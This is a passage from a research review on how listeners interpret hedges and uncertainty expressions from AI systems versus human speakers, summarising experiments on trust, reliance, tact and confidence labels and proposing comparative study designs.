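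People who expect an AI to be confident might read its hedges as more confident for that reason, or they might be surprised by the hedges and read them as less confident. To test which happens, an experimenter would add one question to the four-group design, asking participants before they read anything how confident they expect the speaker to be. Those who expected the most confidence from the AI should give its "probably" the highest ratings under the first explanation and the lowest under the second. A stronger test would use the method of Experiment 7 to teach participants that Algorithm A is accurate and Algorithm B is not, and then show them a "probably" from each about the same question. It would also help to repeat the hedges over a session. Under the first explanation, ratings of the AI's hedges should fall as participants learn how it really talks, while under the second they should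 rise, because the surprise should wear off by the tenth hedge.

The experiment would have to measure implied probability separately because, under the odds formula, a listener who thinks the AI is reliable can believe an answer even when the AI seems to doubt it.

Experiment 1 provides weak evidence for each prediction. A slow response is the nearest thing to a hedge in these data, since it is a sign of doubt that comes from the agent. The same delay lowered the robot's rating by about a quarter more than the person's, which fits the second prediction. But a harder pattern lowered the robot's rating by only about half as much as the person's, which suggests participants thought difficulty didn't affect robots much. Response time seems the better guide to how people read hedges, because difficulty is a property of the picture rather than a signal from the agent. Evidence on the other side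 comes from studies of medical advice, in which some participants still rated chatbots as confident when they spoke tentatively. All of this evidence is too weak to decide between the predictions.

### What unhedged AI advice does to the listener's own certainty

The high confidence people expect of AI would matter less if they kept their own doubts when an AI answered without hedging. Two groups of researchers have measured whether people keep those doubts.

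In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), people planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In the first study, 200 participants could ask for advice that GPT-4 had written, and they did so for 81% of events. They asked more often when confident in the AI and less often when confident in themselves. Because participants chose whether to take advice, any later change in their confidence might have reflected differences between those who took it and those who didn't. The second study therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on two of their four events or on none.

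People who received advice became more confident in the AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on their confidence in themselves is less clear. Colombatto and colleagues describe it as a causal boost, but average self-confidence ended up equal with and without advice. The advice weakened the link between self-confidence before and after planning (slopes of 0.68 with advice and 0.79 without), though this result only just reached significance (p = 0.042). Compared with no advice, it seems to have raised self-confidence in people who started below average and lowered it in those who started above, by 0.11 standard deviations for someone who started one standard deviation from the average. Neither kind of confidence carried over significantly to the last event, which everyone planned alone.

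Participants also read a disclaimer that said AI systems "can make mistakes" and suggested checking important information. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People who received the advice included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who planned without it. Because everyone read the disclaimer, the study can't show whether it helped, but it wasn't enough to make people check the advice thoroughly.

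*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found a far larger effect. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in "Asterix and Obelix". Participants could decline to answer any question, and some could also consult an AI. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

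Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer without having to ask for it, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

The second experiment also measured confidence. People without the AI were right 28% of the time and gave their answers an average confidence of 30 out of 100, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with the AI were right 10% of the time and gave an average of 76. Some of the difference in confidence comes from people who said "I don't know" and reported little confidence. But even if all of them had reported zero, the remaining answers without the AI would have averaged only about 36.

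From the replication onward, the AI's answers came from a fixed set of 18, three for each question, which the researchers had collected from a language model called Step 3.5 Flash. Almost all of them were stated without qualification. Depending on which answer was drawn, a participant read that the animal on the pirate ship was a boar, a crocodile or "typically a wolf", when the correct answer was a sea monster or a griffin. These three answers were incompatible, but none included an expression of doubt. Participants seem to have largely copied what they read. One of the 18 answers would have counted as correct and another partly matched a correct one, so copying everything would have scored between 6% and 11%. Across the experiments, participants who had the AI and no money at stake scored 9%.

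Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain from answering only when they were more than 50% likely to be right. When money was at stake, people with the AI consulted it less often and got more answers right, but they still declined only 2% to 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for people without it. At the rates in the second experiment, someone with the AI would lose about 38 cents over six questions, and someone without it about 7 cents. A hedge could reduce these losses considerably if it brought people's confidence below 50%.

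The experiments can't show whether it would, or whether an AI's flat statement does more damage than a person's. They compared advice from an AI with no advice, and someone who has no idea what is on the bow of the ship might be just as quick to accept "a boar" from a stranger who sounded sure. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people normally move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice, but that figure applies to people who already have their own estimate, which many of these participants probably lacked. Answering the question would require the four-group design, with a human film expert as the second source.

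AI advice can also lower people's certainty if it contradicts an answer they have already given. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld in which 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI, which the researchers had set above or below their own. Their confidence fell afterwards, and it fell further among those who rejected the estimate. The experiment had no group without advice, so part of the fall might have come from being asked twice. Still, participants gave their own number before seeing the AI's, whereas most people in the film experiments read the AI's answer before writing anything down.

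## Experiments on why listeners think a speaker hedged

When a speaker hedges, the listener has to guess why. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "You will possibly lose some of your hearing." The doctor may be unsure. She may be nearly certain but want to break the news gently, or be too modest to present her judgment as settled. She may know how often the condition causes hearing loss, but whether it affects a particular patient may be a matter of chance. Or she may want to avoid blame if she is wrong.

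These reasons imply different probabilities. If the doctor is in doubt, the patient can take "possibly" at face value. If she is being tactful or modest, she probably thinks deafness is more likely than she admits. If the outcome is a matter of chance, "possibly" stands for the known frequency. If she is protecting herself, she could be overstating or understating the probability, since patients complain about both missed diagnoses and false alarms. A listener who thinks an AI and a doctor hedge for different reasons could therefore interpret the same word differently.

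### Doubt or tact

In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then telling them the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common. For each one, participants rated how well ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. They then judged whether the doctor had said "possibly" because he was unsure or to be tactful. The table shows the average probability that participants rated as the best match.

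| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Probability, among those who thought he was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Probability, among those who thought he was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Probability, all participants | 59% | 67% |

"Possibly" implied a higher probability for deafness, as in other studies of severe outcomes. But the illness made almost no difference among people who agreed on the doctor's motive. What changed was how many people thought he was being tactful. The overall figure for deafness is roughly a weighted average:

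0.40 × 55% + 0.60 × 74% = 66%

If only 17% of participants had seen tact in the remark about deafness, the same share as for insomnia, the average would have been about 58%, and there would have been no gap between the illnesses.

The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both illnesses gave average probabilities of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. This supports the explanation based on tact over an older one, that frightening illnesses draw people's attention to higher probabilities. If the older explanation were right, the gap between the illnesses should have appeared in this group too. But participants gave their numbers before they chose a motive, and some may have chosen the motive that fitted the numbers. Telling participants in advance why the doctor hedged would be a better test.

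Listeners have some reason to suspect tact, because speakers do hedge for social reasons. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) asked 132 Americans to tell a friend that the friend's second-hand car had a 50% chance of breaking down, or that the friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing value, using one of seven phrases. Afterwards, participants reported tact or self-protection as their aim about 42% of the time. Across both scenarios, people who wanted to be tactful chose a phrase that was too weak, such as "slightly probable", 39% of the time, compared with 10% for people who only wanted to inform.

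The participants could express tact only by choosing a weaker phrase from the list, so the results may exaggerate how often people show tact this way in conversation. In a thesis with eight preregistered experiments and 4,143 participants, Clelland found that people delivering uncertain bad news tend to be subtly indirect rather than use explicit words such as "possibly". Patients may therefore hear tact in "possibly" more often than doctors intend it.

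Juanchich, Sirota and Butler (2012), in *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers*, proposed that listeners may also take "It is possible that you will lose your investment" as the speaker's protection against blame for a wrong prediction. According to Sirota and Juanchich, listeners who think a speaker is being cautious raise their estimate of the probability of bad news, just as they do for a tactful speaker. Speakers' behaviour supports that adjustment less strongly for caution than for tact. In the car scenario, 10 of the 24 people who wanted to protect themselves understated the risk and another 10 overstated it, presumably because a friend could blame them for either mistake.

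Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, concluded that listeners can suspect politeness in numerical probabilities too. A patient who hears "a 40% chance" from a kind doctor may wonder whether the real figure is higher.

### Understanding a polite remark without believing it

A patient can also understand what a hedge suggests but not believe it. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009) studied this with the word "some" in *When some is actually all*. "Some people hated your speech" suggests that not everybody did, because otherwise the speaker would have said "everybody". They describe "possible" and "certain" as a similar pair to "some" and "all". They found that 42% of people who heard that some people hated their speech thought it possible that everybody had. When the remark was that some people *loved* the speech, only 17% thought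 everybody might have.

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that politeness makes people less likely to infer "not everybody". In *Believing What You're Told*, Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018) suspected that people do make the inference but then doubt the speaker's honesty. They separated the two steps by showing the remark on one screen and the question about everybody on the next. Politeness should affect how long people spend on the remark if it interferes with the inference, and should slow their answers to the question if it makes them doubt the speaker.

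In the second of their two experiments, which had 294 participants in the final analysis, the speaker had talked to everyone in the audience. Among participants told that "some people hated" their speech, 45% thought it possible that everybody had hated it. They took an average of 5.6 seconds to answer, compared with 4.6 seconds for those who thought it wasn't possible. When the remark was that some people loved the speech, the corresponding averages were 4.4 and 4.6 seconds. Reading times for the remark itself did not differ reliably. This pattern is consistent with participants doubting the speaker's honesty, but the test of whether the delay was specific to bad news fell just short of significance (p = 0.08).

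The percentages are also informative. In the first experiment, the speaker had attended the speech but might not have known what everyone thought. Making her better informed in the second experiment reduced the share who thought everybody might have *loved* the speech from 32% to 12.5%. The share who thought everybody might have *hated* it stayed at 45%. Participants seem to have accepted that she knew the answer while doubting that she would tell them. (The comparison is between two experiments, and the second also changed what the listener wanted to find out.)

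People could react the same way to an AI's hedge. Someone may recognise that "This is possibly a viral infection" expresses doubt and still suspect that the AI is holding back a clear answer.

### "I am uncertain" and "It is uncertain"

Small changes in wording can suggest whether uncertainty comes from the speaker's knowledge ("I am uncertain") or from the world ("It is uncertain"). *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017) reports two experiments on how speakers choose between these wordings and two on what listeners conclude from them.

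Speakers choose between "I am" and "It is" partly according to whether the answer can be known. In a study of 131 students in Norway, participants preferred "I am" 88% of the time for facts that somebody could look up, such as whether Toulouse is in France, and 37% of the time for questions that nobody can answer for certain, such as whether there is life on other planets. But in another experiment, with 212 Americans, people who were contradicting someone mostly used the same pronoun as that person. They slightly preferred "It is" (55%), although the researchers had expected them to soften the disagreement with "I am". A listener who takes the pronoun as a sign of modesty may therefore be reading too much into it.

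In the first experiment on listeners, 256 participants read football predictions by Leo, an ordinary member of the public. They thought he was equally sure of the result whichever pronoun he used, but they rated the "It is" predictions as more informative and more likely to be based on statistics. So the wording of a hedge can change what people think a claim is based on without changing how sure they think the speaker is.

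The final experiment also varied the speaker's expertise. The speaker, Miro, had either watched every match for the past five years or seen a few matches five years ago. Participants judged the expert more knowledgeable when he used "I am" and the novice more knowledgeable when he used "It is" (p = 0.011 for the interaction). Their willingness to bet on his prediction followed the same pattern, but the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The pronoun again did not affect how sure he seemed. With 81 participants in four groups of about 20, the experiment is weak evidence by itself, but Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most people preferred "I" advice from a professor and "it" advice from an undergraduate.

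The result suggests the hypothesis that listeners who treat an AI as an expert will think it more knowledgeable when it says "I am not certain" than when it says "It is not certain". If they treat it as a novice, or don't believe that "I" refers to anything with its own judgment, the difference should reverse or disappear. Researchers have tried first-person hedges in medical advice from chatbots, but testing this hypothesis requires comparing the "I" and "It" wordings from both AI and human speakers.

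### A reference game with ChatGPT as the speaker

To make any of these inferences, a listener has to assume that the speaker chose the words for a reason. Mayn and colleagues tested in an experiment whether people assume this of ChatGPT.

On one trial, participants saw a red square, a red circle and a third object that was not red. They received the message "red" and had to work out which object the speaker meant, knowing that the speaker could send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". A speaker who meant the red circle could have sent "circle", which would have left no doubt. There was no message for "square", so a speaker who meant the red square had to send "red". "Red" therefore implies the square, although it literally fits both red objects. Participants divided 100 points among the three objects to show how likely each one was, so someone who ignored the implication would give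 about 50 to the square.

| Speaker, according to the instructions | Average points for the implied object |
|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 |
| Four-year-old child | 56.8 |

ChatGPT's messages moved people about 10 points beyond an even split, half as far as an adult's messages did. Only the 40 people in the ChatGPT condition were new, while the figures for the adult and the child came from an earlier experiment with the same game. The researchers therefore did not randomly assign participants to the three speakers, and some of the gap could reflect a difference between the samples.

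Participants seemed to think ChatGPT was capable of choosing the best message. When the researchers explained the reasoning at the end and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it, the average rating was 4.05 out of 5. Most of those who gave the top rating had still put few points on the implied object. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may believe ChatGPT can choose its words helpfully without expecting it to do so. Alternatively, some participants may not have solved the puzzle until the researchers explained it. Half gave explanations that amounted to guessing when the speaker was ChatGPT, compared with 16 of 40 when the speaker was an adult, and only three openly wondered whether ChatGPT could reason in this way.

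The game contained no hedges. It tested whether people look for implied meaning in general, and its participants had little experience with ChatGPT (2.1 on a five-point scale). The result also depends on the setting. In Das and colleagues' drone task, a fictional "Mission Control" gave the person and the AI assistant the same briefing. After a shortened warning, 92.7% of people's first clicks were on a problem the assistant meant, compared with the 29% expected from the words alone. Das and colleagues think the result differed because the work was framed as a shared task.

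### Which motives people grant an AI

Studies of irony can also show whether people look for a purpose behind an AI's words. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), people interpreted remarks that clashed with their context. They most often interpreted the remarks as ironic, whether they thought the speaker was an AI or a human, but they were more likely to attribute the clash to a misunderstanding when they thought it was an AI. When they judged a remark ironic, they attributed the same motives, friendly humour or sarcasm, to the AI and the human.

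If hedges work the same way, fewer people would see tact in an AI's "possibly", but those who did would take it to mean about the same as a tactful doctor's. Using Bonnefon and Villejoubert's figures, if 20% of listeners saw tact when an AI said "possibly" about deafness, instead of 60%, the implied probability would be 0.80 × 55% + 0.20 × 74% = 59%, compared with 66% for the doctor. The AI's hedge would make deafness seem less likely because more people would take it literally. Answers in the original experiment varied so much that detecting this difference would take nearly 300 people per speaker.

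Direct evidence about why people think an AI expresses uncertainty comes mostly from interviews. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes reactions to AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research that sometimes answers "I don't know". One user valued its honesty. Two saw the answer as a limitation of the system rather than well-judged caution, and another thought AVA was deliberately encouraging people to think for themselves. In a study of 24 people at Aalborg University, some found a chatbot more honest and humble when it expressed uncertainty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a similar reaction to fixed disclaimers. People evidently can see human motives in these messages, but a few interviews don't show how common each reading is, and none of these studies compared the AI with a human expert.

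There is even less evidence on whether people attribute an AI's hedges to a company's caution. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) raises the possibility that hedging could usefully discourage users from assuming they can hold a model accountable. Developers do sometimes make hedging a policy. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a rule that an AI should express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences. A listener who knows about such a rule has reason to think that an AI hedging about a serious illness is more confident than it sounds.

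Each of the following readings is therefore a hypothesis, with its own prediction for the four-group design:

| What listeners think is behind the AI's hedge | Effect of the hedge, compared with a human expert's |
|---|---|
| Real doubt, without tact | Lowers belief more for bad news, and about equally for neutral facts |
| Politeness, as in a person | About the same, with a higher implied probability for severe outcomes from both speakers |
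| The company's fear of blame | Lowers belief less where a mistake could bring a lawsuit, and about equally elsewhere |
| Habit from training | Lowers belief less on every topic, until listeners see the AI answer plainly |

Reading hedges as politeness could also lead people to misjudge praise. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) reports that language models use distancing language even in positive feedback, where people tend not to. It predicts that readers will take hedged praise as more negative than the model's answer warrants. Readers would make this mistake if they assumed that an AI, like a tactful colleague, hedges to hide criticism. If they thought it hedged everything out of habit, they should take the praise at face value.

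Illness is a poor topic for separating these explanations, because a serious diagnosis calls for tact and also exposes a company to blame. A better test would compare criticism of someone's poem, which calls for tact but carries little legal risk, with advice on the safe dose of a medicine, which carries legal risk but calls for little tact. If people discount an AI's "probably" about the dose but not about the poem, they probably think the AI is hedging to protect the company from legal liability.

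## Experiments that vary the hedge and keep the speaker fixed

Most experiments on hedging involve only one kind of speaker, so each can measure how much a hedge changes people's response to either a human or an AI, which is one of the two brackets in the interaction formula. Oba and Berger's *How Hedges Impact Persuasion* traces the research on human speakers, which is older, to studies of courtroom testimony that grouped hedges with "uh" and other marks of "powerless" speech. Such speech tends to be less persuasive, but experiments on hedges alone found that they reduced persuasion, increased it or made no difference.

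### Doubt about the adviser and doubt about the game

"I'm not sure, but" makes an adviser sound less confident and makes the advice less definite. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated the two effects in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Most participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. They received advice, supposedly from a different person for each game, and rated it. Gaertig and Simmons took the advice from betting markets, so it was always good.

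Advisers who began with "I am not sure, but" got lower ratings. Those who gave a range, such as 197 to 217 points, did not. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post that quotes the results at length, reports that people rated "a 57% chance" of a Chicago Cubs win above a flat prediction that the Cubs would win. When they had to choose between an adviser who gave a rough percentage and one who gave a flat prediction, more than 80% chose the percentage. People also liked high percentages, such as 73% or 85%, better than ones near 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Advisors Afford to Give Uncertain Advice?*

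The results for words are less consistent. Saying that the Cubs were "more likely" to win did not lower an adviser's ratings, but saying that they would "probably" win did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) treats "probably" as the one exception. That exception makes the findings harder to apply to chatbots, which mostly express uncertainty in words like "probably".

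One explanation is that baseball fans know nobody can be sure who will win, so an adviser who says 57% seems to understand the odds, while one who says "I am not sure" seems to lack knowledge. Lohre (2020) suggests in a conference poster that an adviser's credibility may depend on whether listeners blame the uncertainty on the adviser or on chance. If so, a percentage should help an adviser less when the answer is something a person could know, such as the capital of Mauritania.

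### Ranges and bare admissions in official statistics

Statistical agencies also have to choose how to express uncertainty when they publish an estimate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of doing this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), included 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care. One group also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)". Another read that there was "some uncertainty about that percentage" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

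The range lowered trust in the figure slightly or not at all, and did not affect trust in the people who produced it. The bare admission lowered both. In earlier experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a bare admission lowered trust in the figure by about 0.55 standard deviations, a substantial effect, while single words such as "estimated" or "around" made no difference.

These results don't show that people trust numbers more than words, because the range gave the size of the uncertainty and the sentence didn't. A fair comparison would need a sentence that was just as specific, such as "it could be as low as one in ten or as high as one in three". The wider literature is also mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite one study in which a range around forecast COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists, and another in which a warning that a GDP estimate would probably be revised did not lower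 trust in its source. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and found that the effects vary with the type of uncertainty.

Ratings of trust also don't show whether people act on uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023). People made a forecast, saw an adviser's best guess with or without an interval around it, and in most of the studies chose whether their own forecast or the adviser's would determine their bonus. They chose the adviser's about three percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The effect went in that direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was significant in seven.

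The adviser was a statistical model in ten of the studies and a human in two, so this is mostly evidence about algorithms. People also seem to have used the interval partly to judge their own forecasts. In a study of COVID-19 deaths, adding an interval raised the weight people gave the advice from 0.49 to 0.56 when their first forecast fell outside it, and lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 when their forecast fell inside. Kagawa and colleagues' subway forecasters likewise tended to keep a forecast that the interval covered. None of the 12 studies tested a verbal hedge.

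### "I believe" and "looks like"

Oba and Berger did test verbal hedges, in six studies of recommendations. They distinguish hedges by how likely they make the claim sound and by whether the speaker takes a personal view ("I feel like") or a general one ("it feels like"). In two of the studies, participants chose which of two articles about holiday destinations to read. The first article took longer to read for the same pay, but it came with a comment presented as an earlier participant's.

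| Comment on the longer article | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| *First study* | |
| "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| *Second study* | |
| "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

"I guess" had a negative effect, and "I believe" apparently did not. The evidence that a personal hedge does no harm is weak, though, because each group had only about 37 people. The data in the second study are compatible with anything from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 17 when "looks to me like" replaces the plain statement. The advantage of "looks to me like" over "looks like" was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

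A larger study gives better evidence for that advantage. When 400 people read a comment about a product such as a blender, personal hedges like "I'd argue" persuaded them more than general ones like "arguably" (4.86 against 4.38 on a seven-point scale). Readers also thought the person using the personal hedge was more confident. Oba and Berger reason that people who say "I" present the claim as their own, so listeners infer that they are fairly sure of it.

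This doesn't hold for every phrase. In Juanchich and colleagues' football experiments, Leo seemed equally sure whether he used "I am" or "It is". The effect can also depend on the speaker, even when all the speakers are human. In another study, Oba and Berger asked 456 people to imagine a restaurant server recommending a dish, and varied both the hedge and the server's experience. Changing "it feels like" to "I feel like" made an experienced server more persuasive by 0.84 points and a new one by only 0.33 (p = 0.016 for the interaction). Similarly, in a study of used cars, a trusted mechanic gained 0.35 points by saying "almost certainly" instead of "it feels like", while someone who knew little about cars gained nothing.

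However, Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which a food critic's restaurant review was more persuasive when the critic expressed uncertainty. People expect experts to be certain, so the doubt surprised them and they read the review more carefully. Careful reading makes a message more persuasive only if it contains good arguments, and the mechanic's one-line opinion contained none. This suggests that an AI's unexpected "I'm not certain" might make a well-argued answer more persuasive and one without arguments less persuasive.

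According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems certain. Advisers who are less confident on average can also seem more expert if their confidence varies more from one prediction to the next.

### A trivia game with an AI called Marvin

The best-known early experiment on an AI's hedges is in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-five people played a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. For each of 106 questions about the capitals of obscure countries, they saw the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", but not the answer. They then decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

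People relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when he expressed certainty and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when he expressed doubt. Plain openings such as "The answer is" led people to rely on him about as often as expressions of certainty did, so people seem to have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that Marvin knew the answer.

With the language models of the time, relying on confident answers had little benefit. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, a set of four-option exam questions. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. In a version of the game with scores, players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. At those rates, relying on every confident answer would earn an average of 0.06 points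 per question, while relying on every doubtful one would lose 0.36, so people were right to look up the hedged answers.

In the scored version, players saw the full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds how they had done. For one group of 25, Marvin was confident when right and hesitant when wrong. For another, he gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions and then behaved like the first Marvin. The second group scored lower than the first, even after he improved. For a third group, Marvin hedged five right answers early on. Their scores fell in the rounds with the misplaced hedges, but Zhou and colleagues report a lasting loss only for the group with the overconfident Marvin. This fits the older finding that a mistake damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it.

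In *REL-A.I*, the same researchers (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) ran three experiments with 50 people each, using a similar game with hidden answers. They kept the hedge constant and changed its context. One experiment compared two agents that both used moderate phrases such as "I believe it's", but one otherwise expressed certainty and the other doubt. People relied on the moderate phrases less when they came from the agent that was usually certain.

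Schuster and Degen found the same pattern with human speakers in the gumball experiment, so people seem to adjust to an AI's hedging habits in the same direction as to a person's. The two experiments measured different things, so they can't show whether the two adjustments are equally large.

People also relied about 10% more on the same phrases when a question involved calculation. They may expect computers to be good at arithmetic, or they may think "I believe" is safer to rely on in arithmetic than in law, whoever says it. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations because it had no human speaker.

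*REL-A.I.* reports a 30% difference in reliance between people who thought an agent more competent and people who thought it less so. This is a correlation. Participants rated the agent's competence after the game, so someone who had relied on it a lot might have rated it highly for that reason. The researchers got better evidence of cause by adding greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to randomly chosen replies. The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by less than 2%.

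### Confidence labels that don't match the answers

Both trivia studies used phrases from models that are now several generations old. A more recent paper, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when an AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. After each answer, they saw a suggestion from a simulated AI labelled in Italian as "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could then change their answer.

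The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. Its confidence label matched the answer on eight puzzles (high confidence when right, low when wrong) and was reversed on seven. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

People were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was labelled high confidence, whether that answer was right or wrong. Fregosi and colleagues measured how often people who had started with a wrong answer kept it when the AI suggested the right one. The odds of keeping it were about 1 to 2 when the AI's answer was labelled high confidence and about 6 to 1 when it was labelled low confidence. When people had started with the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one, the odds of switching were 0.46 to 1 with the high-confidence label and 0.14 to 1 with the low-confidence label.

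Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label correctly indicated whether the AI was right only eight times. That is barely better than a coin toss, yet people gave the label considerable weight. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch, because they rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the label fitted the answer (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But a person who could partly solve the puzzle would also find a confident right answer more useful than a confident wrong one, even without sensing how reliable the labels were overall.

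Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of these differences could come from the puzzles. The experiment can show that "slightly confident" led to less reliance than "highly confident", but because all the advice had a label, it can't show whether either label changed reliance compared with unlabeled advice.

### Whether "I" helps people and hurts AI

Human and AI speakers both seem to gain from sounding confident, but they appear to differ in how first-person hedges affect listeners. Human recommendations were more persuasive with personal hedges than with general ones. For AI, Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people relied less on answers hedged with a personal pronoun than on answers hedged without one. These results alone don't show that listeners welcome "I" from a person and distrust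 it from a machine.

The wording alone could explain the contrast. The pronoun ties the speaker to a recommendation in "I believe this will be a great article", but to a doubt in "I'm not sure, but", the phrase Kim and colleagues' AI used. If saying "I" shows that speakers stand behind their words, as Oba and Berger argue, it should strengthen the recommendation in the first case and the doubt in the second, whether the speaker is a human or an AI. Gaertig and Simmons's human advisers were also judged less favorably when they said "I am not sure". Oba and Berger list "I'm not sure if" among their personal hedges, but their experiments never compared it with an impersonal version such as "it's not clear if".

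The two findings also have different baselines. "Looks to me like" did better than "looks like" but no better than the plain statement. People who say that first-person hedges lower agreement with an AI usually mean compared with an unhedged answer. A first-person hedge could easily do better than an impersonal one and still do worse than a plain answer, for both kinds of speaker.

How much "I" adds to a hedge also depends on the topic. A server who says "I feel like this is an excellent choice" may have eaten the dish, so the "I" suggests some evidence. It adds much less in response to a medical question with a right answer.

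There is still some reason to expect people to read an AI's hedges differently. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator?*, Oba and Berger found in a later version of their work that personal hedges had less of an advantage when the speaker was a brand. The article also suggests that brands can recover the benefit by speaking through humanlike agents. A chatbot resembles both, since it speaks for a company and calls itself "I". Saying "I think" should help a chatbot about as much as it helps a person if listeners think of it as a character, but only a little if they think of the company.

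### Why subtracting one study from another doesn't work

Subtracting the human figure from the AI figure could mislead, because the two measure different outcomes. Reliance on Marvin, the AI, fell from about 90% after a plain opening to about 10% after a hedge, a drop of 80 points. A human speaker's "I guess" cut the share who chose the longer article from 63% to 20%, a drop of 43 points. The interaction formula gives 80 − 43 = +37 points, which would mean that a hedge reduces reliance on an AI nearly twice as much as reliance on a person.

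That number is meaningless, because the speaker is only one of many things that differ:

difference between the studies = interaction + effect of everything else that differs

Marvin's players saw 106 openings in a row with the answers hidden, so they had little besides the hedge to judge by. The readers saw one comment and could also consider how interesting the articles sounded. Doubting Marvin meant looking up a capital later, while doubting the commenter meant a shorter task for the same money. The hedges were also worded differently. Within each experiment, random assignment makes the people who read the hedge similar to those who read the plain statement, but it doesn't make Marvin's players similar to the readers.

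Comparing even two very similar studies can be misleading. Gaertig and Simmons ran two studies with the same question about baseball games, the same interval width, and about 1,200 people in each. The adviser was a statistical model in one study and a human in the other.

| | Statistical model | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the advice when it had no interval | 39.6% | 31.1% |
| Chose the advice when it had an interval | 40.5% | 35.4% |
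| Estimated effect of the interval | +1.0 points | +4.4 points |
| First guesses that fell outside the interval | 6.9% | 24.6% |
| Effect when the guess was outside | +11.8 points | +12.9 points |
| Effect when the guess was inside | −0.4 points | +1.8 points |

The effect of admitting uncertainty was significant for the human and not for the model, but the difference between the two effects is 3.4 points with a standard error of about 2.2. That is compatible with no difference, so the result doesn't establish that admitting uncertainty helps people more than it helps algorithms.

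About half of that difference probably has nothing to do with the adviser. Gaertig and Simmons gave the model good forecasts and the human random ones, so the human's intervals missed people's own guesses more often, and those are the cases in which an interval has most effect. If 24.6% of guesses had also fallen outside the model's intervals, its effect would have been about:

0.754 × (−0.4) + 0.246 × 11.8 = 2.6 points

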